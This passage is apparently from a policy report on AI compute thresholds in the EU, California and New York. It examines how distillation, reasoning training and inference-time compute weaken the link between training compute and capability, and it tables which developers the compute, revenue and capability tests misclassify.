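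But R1 is a poor example of distillation putting a regulated capability in a model below the threshold, because the teacher was probably below it too. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about as much as the 32-billion-parameter student. The R1 students show that a developer can transfer reasoning ability with little additional compute, but not how much a student this size would gain from a teacher trained with fifty times the compute.

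Distillation has since become routine among developers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that Alibaba put its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through several stages of reinforcement learning, but used none for the 8-billion-parameter version, which learned to reason from the larger model. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to teach the two smaller ones, according to Epoch AI. Companies distil mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run, so they would have a reason to do it even if no law set a compute threshold.

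### The accusations of 2026

Some developers may also be distilling their competitors' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek and others were free-riding on its investments.

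The US government later made similar claims. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* describes an 8 September advisory from the National Security Agency and other bodies, and a separate claim by Anthropic about seven China-based laboratories. None of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

Neither The Tech Portal nor Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) printed a reply from the three companies that Anthropic named in February. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier suspicion about its use of OpenAI's models in the 2025 revision of its R1 paper. It wrote that V3's pre-training data came from web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, it said, but it had not included them on purpose. This is a partial answer at best, because it predates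 Anthropic's accusation and covers little of the training after pre-training.

Anthropic competes with the accused companies and, as Semafor notes, has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's AI progress. Its count of exchanges doesn't show how many ended up in training data or how much they improved any model. Still, the alleged scale is large enough to matter, since DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to train the distilled R1 models.

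Counting the compute the teacher uses to generate its outputs would make almost no difference in such a case. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens and the teacher were as large as the hypothetical one above, generating those tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold.

### How far a student can go

Students do best on the kind of task they were taught. DeepSeek's smallest R1 student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on 500 competition mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-4o's 74.6%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 33.8%, against 49.9% for GPT-4o and 71.5% for R1. A small model can learn methods for solving mathematics problems from worked examples, but the science questions also require a lot of factual knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

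This gap is reassuring about very small students, because expert help with a weapon probably requires wide knowledge as well as good reasoning. It is less reassuring about larger ones, since the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% on the same science test, well above GPT-4o. But these are ordinary academic tests, and a government worried about pathogens would need to test directly whether a student can help someone develop them.

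A student may also lose its teacher's safety training. DeepSeek trained R1 using reinforcement learning with a safety model, itself trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no documented equivalent for the distilled models. Anthropic likewise expects illicitly distilled models to lack safeguards. It has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. A developer who collects only solutions to mathematics and coding problems gives the student few examples of refusing dangerous requests, so the student can be easier to misuse than its teacher even if it is less capable.

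Distillation mostly helps developers catch up, since a student model needs a teacher model that already has the ability. DeepSeek's paper concludes that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. New dangers should therefore usually appear first above the threshold, but the warning may be short, because a developer that can query the teacher doesn't have to wait for better training methods.

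A student can surpass its teacher if the developer combines the strengths of several teachers, or distils first and then adds reinforcement learning. A laboratory can also keep its best model private and release only the student, which may then be the most capable model available to the public. A compute threshold would still cover the laboratory but may miss the released model.

### Should the teacher's training count?

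Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would close the gap, but the student's own size would then barely affect the result. For example, a software company might train a one-billion-parameter model to book dental appointments, using 100 million tokens of answers from the hypothetical teacher. The company's own training would take 6 × 10^17 FLOP, but the total would be more than 2 × 10^26. If 5,000 companies did the same, all 5,000 models would be above the American threshold.

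Many of these would be too specialised to count as foundation models, but that would not exclude the small general-purpose chatbots that hobbyists and university groups also make by distillation. The regulator would also have to decide which links between models count, since a teacher model may itself have been distilled from another, and almost any model trained on recent web pages has been trained partly on other models' output.

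A minimum size for the student would exclude most of the harmless cases. New York's deleted clause set the minimum at $5 million in compute cost, which buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier. The hypothetical student, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have fallen below that minimum. A legislature would also have to specify whether the minimum applies to the student's whole training or only to the distillation step. For the largest Qwen-based R1 student, the whole training took more than 2,000 times as much compute as the distillation step.

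In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Heim and two co-authors doubt that rules for each technique can keep up. They recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They also warn that every definition encourages developers to find designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

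They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This is meant to catch false reports, but it would also identify strong students without burdening the dental company. A regulator could then ask the developer which teacher it used and test the student for dangerous abilities. This would work better in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. California's and New York's laws give regulators no such power, so the developer of a student below 10^26 would have no new duties there, however well the student performed.

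## Why do reasoning training and inference-time compute weaken the link between training compute and capability?

Reasoning training and inference-time compute can both make a model much more capable while adding little or nothing to its total training compute. Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. It is a kind of post-training, so it counts toward the thresholds in California, New York and the EU, but it has so far added more capability per operation than pre-training. Inference-time compute is the compute a finished model uses to answer, and no training threshold includes it.

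People often conflate reasoning training with inference-time compute because the same products rely on both. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length, and the model then used a lot of compute on each hard question. A legislature could correct for reasoning training by counting it differently. Inference-time compute is harder to correct for because it varies from one question to the next.

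### How a model reasons, and what it costs

In reasoning training, a developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its working. The program checks the final answers, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the working that led to correct answers more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model learns to break problems into steps and correct some of its own mistakes.

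Running a trained model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, add a term that grows with the length of the text, which this example ignores. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10^16. Its training compute is the same in both cases.

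A user can also spend inference compute on many separate attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a p = 5% chance of being correct, a hundred tries give a 99.4% chance of at least one correct answer. The user still has to recognise that answer, which is easy for a program that must pass a set of tests but much harder for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try out. Taking the most common answer takes less effort, but it works only if the model is right often enough. On a question with two possible answers, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' formula shows that the chance of a large vote picking the correct one approaches 100% when p is above one half and 0% when p is below it.

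### Results from 2024 and 2025

The essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high (o1 set to reason at length). The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The essay estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount of compute for further pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

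If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure Kumar and Manning use, the reasoning training would have raised the total to at most 4.2 × 10^25. A regulator who saw only the totals would have thought GPT-4o and o1 nearly identical. But OpenAI has not published the compute for o1 or confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, so these figures are informed guesses. The comparison also combines the effects of reasoning training and inference compute, because o1-high used far more inference compute than GPT-4o.

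DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to its V3 base model. According to the same essay, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. V3 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, so the total for R1-Zero was about 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper companion to o1, also did well in mathematics and coding, so smaller models can benefit too.

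By 2025 the effect was large enough to reverse the growth in training compute from one GPT model to the next. Earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times the size of the one before, and if that had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training achieves the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old post-training. A developer that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations could therefore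 need little more than 2 × 10^25, and would no longer meet California's compute test.

Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The figure also covers only the final training run. Epoch cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI was using more compute overall, and a threshold based on research spending would have captured the increase.

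Epoch also found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so three times that is about 6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, so some of the models trained with the most compute were not the best ones.

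### The exchange rate between training and inference

Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that a developer could cut training compute by about a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. The best evidence from 2026 gives a similar estimate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by estimated training compute and compared how many tokens they wrote during standard tests. Ruiloba Portilla did this work through a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though the views are the author's own.

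Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. These counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

The smaller model may need less extra inference when it is measured in operations rather than tokens, because each of its tokens takes less compute. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as they do when a developer balances model size against data, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. With 14 times as many tokens, the smaller model would then use only about 4.5 times as much compute as the larger one.

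Replacing training compute with inference compute saves the most money for those who use the model least. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the smaller model's extra tokens cost about $1.50 per test. Training with 10^24 operations instead of 10^25 saves roughly $6 million at mid-2024 prices. A company that answers questions for millions of customers would eventually spend more on the extra inference than it had saved on training, but someone with a few questions about a pathogen would not.

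But inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. How well the substitution works also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on a customer-service test the smaller one gained more. Harder tests generally favoured the larger model, which is mildly reassuring if dangerous tasks are also hard.

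These results describe models at one point in time. The number of tokens at which performance peaks has generally been rising, so newer models can make use of more inference, although the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Most of the training figures for closed models are estimates, and the tests lean toward science and mathematics. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with filtering, which a determined user would probably try on a problem with a checkable answer.

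### Tools and teams of models

The software around a model can add capability in the same way. Epoch AI and its co-authors cite Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude models to programming tools and databases. They also report that OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without. Neither improvement adds to total training compute. Tools also increase inference use. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, a single task can become dozens of model calls once an agent searches, checks its work and starts other agents.

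Several models can also work together. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, describes a system that combined smaller open models, each trained with less than 10^26 operations, and outperformed leading models. The result is old, and the leading models of the time were probably below 10^26 too, so it does not show a combination of unregulated models beating a regulated one. The statutes leave open whether a regulator should add up the training compute of all the models in such a system. SB 53's definitions apply to a single foundation model.

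### Ord's two scenarios

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect on thresholds depends on what developers use the additional inference for. He considers one future in which most of it goes into answering users' questions and another in which most of it goes into training the next model. He expects a mixture in practice.

If most of the inference goes into answering questions, a training threshold will miss models it should cover. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rates, that much more inference would be worth between about 700 and 3,000 times the training, a range that includes the 1,000-fold difference in Ord's example. But the exchange would have to hold over four orders of magnitude of inference, and Epoch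 AI finds that it works only within a limited span, often a few orders. Ord acknowledges that the gains plateau, but notes that developers keep pushing the plateaus back, since o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

Ord expects the danger to appear first in a few important tasks, because nobody could afford such a large increase on every task. This changes the risk from stolen or openly published models. Stealing a model to run a rival business would be worth less, because the thief would still have to pay for all the inference. But a thief who wanted help with one weapon could concentrate the spending on that task, so more models would be good enough.

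In the training scenario, a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. After 40 days of training, its rating was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search during play, the final network still reached 3,055, so training had given it professional-level skill, and search at inference added more than 2,000 points.

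Nobody has shown that the same loop works for language models over many rounds. Unlike a game of Go, an essay or a research plan has no clear winner. Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions increasingly favour the loop, because developers are training smaller models on more data and inference is getting much cheaper. However, the data cannot show whether any laboratory is running it.

A threshold works better in this scenario, at least on paper. Ord points out that inference used in training counts as training compute under the EU's rules, so it would raise a model's total. However, the obligations apply only when a company places a model on the EU market, and a laboratory could keep improving a model internally for months before that. California's law applies earlier, from the start of a qualifying run, but as with distillation, it is unclear whether compute used to generate the training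 data counts.

### Will totals rise again?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably answer that reasoning training's small share of total compute was temporary. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the compute for reasoning training then grew tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pre-training. Suppose a model has 6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training. Post-training at 1% of that brings the total to 6.06 × 10^25, and a tenfold increase in post-training brings it only to 6.6 × 10^25. A second tenfold increase brings it to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

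xAI's Grok 4 reportedly reached that point in 2025, with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Epoch AI puts its total at about 5 × 10^26. In September 2025, Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI would by then have learned to use reinforcement learning at a larger scale.

Further gains from reasoning training may also require much more compute. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the inference gain. Epoch AI finds it hard to draw strong conclusions from the charts, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and plotted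 few points. If Ord is right, though, developers that want the best reasoning models will have to exceed the thresholds by a wide margin.

This answer holds for leading developers but not for those satisfied with the early gains, which take little compute. R1-Zero's improvement took less than 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, and a developer can stop there.

### Is inference compute concentrated enough?

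The corresponding defence for inference is that heavy use requires many chips, which few companies have. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that worked with these five companies could in principle learn who was using inference on a very large scale.

However, these companies rent out much of the compute they own. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the rest probably includes use by smaller language-model companies and people running open models. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many sites, so monitoring the largest data centres would reveal less. The same chips are also becoming more productive. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold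 in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Concentration is therefore a fair defence against the worry that an unregulated company will serve a frontier-level model to millions of people. It is less help against someone using a model for a few dangerous tasks. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the inference costs $100, which anyone can pay without owning a data centre. Prices are also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though the rate varied widely between score levels. At that rate, a result that needed $100,000 of inference would cost about $1,400 a year later.

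### Could a law count inference?

Some proposals keep the threshold but change what it counts. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests considering reinforcement-learning compute, or even inference compute, as well as the training total. Counting compute for reasoning training is feasible because the developer finishes that training before release and has the records. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, which R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, at roughly 8 × 10^23, would have exceeded. That limit is part of a ban, but a legislature could also use a separate post-training threshold for a reporting duty.

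Ord describes a threshold with two levels. It would cover models pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models above a lower level, such as 10^24, if the developer had trained them to use a lot of inference. He admits that this would make the threshold more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also cover many more companies, since reasoning training is now routine.

Another option is to combine training and inference in one score. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that accuracy tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so a simple score could add the logarithms of the two amounts, with a weight on inference. Suppose T is training compute and m is the inference used, as a multiple of an ordinary short answer. If a tenfold saving in training costs 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, the weight on inference should be about 1 ÷ 1.4, or 0.7:

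score = log10(T) + 0.7 × log10(m)

A model trained with 10^26 operations that gives short answers scores 26, so a legislature might set the threshold there.

| Training compute | Inference multiple | Score | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1 | 26.0 | At the threshold |
| 10^25 | 1 | 25.0 | No |
| 10^25 | 100 | 26.4 | Yes |
| 10^20 | 10^9 | 26.3 | Yes |

The last row is absurd, because no amount of reasoning would make a model that small perform like a frontier model. A sum of logarithms lets reasoning substitute for training compute without limit, but real scores reach a plateau. A legislature could fix this by setting a minimum for training compute. The two middle rows are a worse problem, because they describe the same model in different uses. The developer might offer only short answers, while a customer writes a program that requests a hundred of them and picks the best.

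Nobody knows a model's inference compute before release, so it also lacks an advantage that Heim and Koessler claim for training compute. The developer of an open model may never learn the figure. Counting all the inference a model ever performs would mostly measure its popularity, so a widely used homework assistant would score higher than a model that one group ran at great length on a single cyberattack.

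Other proposals regulate inference directly, through the companies that provide it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that the literature had no comprehensive framework for this. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classified twenty measures for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of finished models. Ansari rates the measures by whether their technology is available, and fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. But Ansari finds none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings also do not cover people who run models on their own computers, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model.

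Ansari separates four roles that a training threshold treats as one: the developer, the company that runs the model, the user, and anyone who modifies the model or builds tools around it. Each controls part of the inference. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who use a lot of inference compute, as some have proposed they do for training. But they would have to look for patterns among huge numbers of small requests, possibly spread over many accounts. Monitoring individual questions also intrudes on privacy far more than recording a training run.

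Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" can cover reasoning at the time of use. It may not need to, because a regulator can leave inference out of the trigger and still require covered developers to test their models with plenty of it. Ord reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already makes developers take inference compute into account when they assess risk. Requiring such tests is the most practical of the proposals for models above the threshold, because the developer chooses the inference budget and can state it alongside the result. Developers of models below the threshold would not have to run these tests unless the regulator had another reason to ask for them.

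## Which developers do the single tests misclassify?

According to published estimates, the compute tests have left out Chinese developers whose models are close to the world's best, while a revenue test used alone covers companies whose models are more than a year behind. A revenue test would probably also have given Anthropic only the lighter duties in 2025, when it already had one of the leading models. There is no official list of the developers the rules should cover, so whether these count as errors depends on the standard used.

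This section uses two standards to judge which developers the obligations should cover. A developer meets the first if it has a model close to the frontier on a public index of general capability. It meets the second if the developer or a government institute has reported a hazardous capability in one of its models. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, does not meet the first standard, but there is a strong case for including it under the second.

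### Two yardsticks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. As of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5.

Suppose a developer counts as near the frontier if its best model scores within eight points of the leading model, which is about seven months of progress. The cutoff is then 154.5, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all clear it.

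The eight-point margin is a judgement. A seven-point margin would exclude Meta and DeepSeek, which both score 155.2, give or take about two points. Two weeks later, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That would raise the cutoff to 158, above the 1 September scores of every developer except OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can therefore stop being "near the frontier" simply because a rival has released a better model.

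A measure based on hazard does not change in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. On this evidence, both companies belong on any list of developers with hazardous models.

AISI also tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow cyber tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 on the ECI, so Z.ai falls below the frontier bar. But if Opus 4.6 was dangerous enough to justify safety duties in February, GLM-5.2 was dangerous enough to justify them in June, because its cyber skills are similar.

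The hazard yardstick is also incomplete, because it depends on somebody testing the model and publishing the result. A developer with no published result may have a harmless model or an unexamined one. General scores can also miss narrow skills. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their field. A general score would be a poor guide to models like Cisco's Antares, which search code for vulnerabilities.

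### Thirteen developers under four tests

The table applies each test separately, although California and New York apply the revenue test only to developers that have already met the compute test. The research test uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year.

The compute figures come from Epoch's mid-2025 list of large models and its 2026 comparison of open and closed models. The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are minimums inferred from their early-2025 run rates. "Unknown" means that the available estimates do not settle the result. A dash means that the table gives no figure, although one may exist.

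| Developer | Largest estimated training run (FLOP) | 2025 revenue, with affiliates | Yearly research spending | Best ECI score by mid-August 2026 | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? | Revenue over $500 million? | Research over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^26 (GPT-4.5, February 2025) | Over $5 billion | About $9 billion on compute alone (2025, projected) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
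| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, May 2025; speculative) | Over $1 billion | — | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Very probably |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023); newer models unknown | Over $100 billion | — | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Very probably |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025; preliminary); newer models unknown | Over $100 billion | — | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Very probably |
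| xAI, now within SpaceX | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4, July 2025) | Billions, through SpaceX | — | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024) | Over $100 billion | — | 143.1 (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2, July 2024) | — | — | 142.5 (Mistral Medium 3.5) | Yes | Unknown | — | — |
| DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10^24 (V3.2, December 2025); V4 unknown | — | — | 155.2 (V4 Pro, August version) | Not by V3.2 | Not by V3.2 | — | — |
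| Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 (Kimi K2.5, January 2026); K3 unknown | — | — | 157.3 (Kimi K3) | Not by K2.5 | Not by K2.5 | — | — |
| Z.ai | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus, 2024); GLM-5.2 unknown | — | — | 152.0 (GLM-5.2) | Yes | Unknown | — | — |
| Xiaomi | — | Over $10 billion | — | — | — | — | Yes | — |
| Safe Superintelligence | — | Little or none | — | — | — | — | Very probably not | — |
| Thinking Machines | — | Little; no product until late 2025 | — | 150.2 (Inkling-Small) | — | — | Very probably not | — |

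The two "probably" entries for Anthropic and Google rest on thin evidence. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, falls on both sides of the American threshold. A forum discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 each used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Given Epoch's figure for GPT-4, that would be between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26.

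xAI's "probably" for research comes from the size of its runs. At the prices discussed earlier, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations would have cost between $350 million and $700 million, before any experiments or salaries. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Part of that served customers, but if only a tenth went to research, one quarter would have brought the company to about $1 billion.

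### Nobody has to publish the number

Commentators disagree about whether any model exceeds 10^26. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, an explainer published after Newsom signed SB 53, states that no current foundation model meets the threshold and that training runs are "several orders of magnitude" smaller. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above the threshold is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

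Epoch's account is much better supported. Epoch estimated 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 from the chips available, the length of training and statements by xAI. Its later data give 3.5 × 10^26, still well above the threshold. Even GPT-4, from 2023, was within a factor of five of 10^26 by Epoch's estimate, so a gap of several orders of magnitude is implausible.

The Brookings explainer also contradicts itself. It counts about five to eight companies as covered by the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But if no model had passed 10^26, the law could cover only companies that had started a run intended to pass it. The explainer seems to treat revenue above $500 million as sufficient on its own, when the statute also requires a company to meet the compute test. It does not name xAI, the developer with the best-documented runs above the threshold.

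Such confusion is possible because developers rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, but rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. Those nine models came from companies such as Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and xAI, which had published or described enough for Epoch to calculate a total. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

For many of the others, Epoch estimated training compute from benchmark scores, using the method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which now include nearly all leading models.

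A revised compute estimate can move a model across a threshold. Epoch's mid-2025 list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold, but Epoch's 2026 data put the same model at 3.8 × 10^26, well above it. The 2026 data include no estimate for Claude Opus 4.

This uncertainty mainly affects outsiders, since a developer can count its own operations. SB 53 does not require a release report to state the model's training compute. If a company publishes no report, outsiders cannot tell whether it is below the threshold or breaking the law. The compute test is easy to check only with access to the developer's records or its cloud provider's.

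### Strong models on small budgets

The compute test most clearly misclassifies Moonshot and DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, little more than half the EU's threshold, and scored 148.2 on the ECI. xAI's Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute and scored 146.9. A compute test can therefore place two models of about the same ability almost two orders of magnitude apart. The comparison does not prove that Moonshot's model was better, because Grok 4 came out six months earlier and the margins of error overlap.

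Transformer reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked methods its rivals had developed. If they are right, the compute test partly measured xAI's inefficiency.

DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 with about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, while Mistral Large 2 scored about 129 with five times as many. Much of the gap is because the Mistral model is more than a year older, but it is still above the EU's compute threshold while DeepSeek's stronger model is below it. Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, is also above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25 operations according to Epoch.

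These cases are stronger evidence of past errors than of present ones, because Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 and DeepSeek has released V4, and the table has no compute estimates for either model. K3 would have passed the EU's threshold if it used 1.7 times as much compute as K2.5, and California's if it used 17 times as much. V4 would have needed 2.4 times as much compute as V3.2 to pass the EU's threshold and 24 times as much to pass California's. Ordinary growth in compute could therefore have already taken both companies over the EU's threshold, but California's is much further away.

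A similar error can occur within a company that the law already covers, and a count of covered companies would miss it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 3.8 × 10^26 operations and scored 137.6, while GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 and scored 150. Both came out before SB 53 took effect, but only GPT-4.5 would have been a frontier model under its definitions. OpenAI would have remained a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but it would have owed a release report only for that weaker model.

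### Money without a leading model, and the reverse

A revenue test used alone makes the opposite mistake most often. Nvidia earns more than $100 billion a year, mainly from chips. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, scored 143.1, which the leading models had passed about 14 months earlier. Under that test, Nvidia would owe the same duties as OpenAI. Xiaomi would too, because of its revenue from phones and household electronics, regardless of what its language models could do.

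California avoids this result by also requiring a large training run. But Meta's record is a reason to be cautious about calling a rich company harmless. Its Llama 4 Maverick was almost 12 points behind the best model in April 2025, and a year later its Muse Spark was six points behind. A company with that much money can buy chips and hire researchers quickly, so a regulator may have good reason to be familiar with it before it catches up.

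Thinking Machines has the reverse profile. It announced a $2 billion funding round in July 2025, before it had released a product, so its 2025 revenue was almost certainly far below $500 million. A year later, its Inkling-Small scored 150.2, level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 11 months earlier. The score misses the eight-point bar but is far above Nvidia's, yet a revenue test counts Nvidia as a large developer and Thinking Machines as a small one.

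Inkling-Small also scored slightly higher than Inkling, its larger sibling, although the margins of error overlap.

Neither yardstick can establish whether a test misclassifies Safe Superintelligence. When the company started in 2024, it announced that it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, and it raised $1 billion within months. An unreleased model has no public benchmark scores, and a government institute cannot evaluate it without the company's help. Even if the company began a training run above 10^26 operations, California would not require a safety plan from it while its revenue stayed low, or a release report until it released a model.

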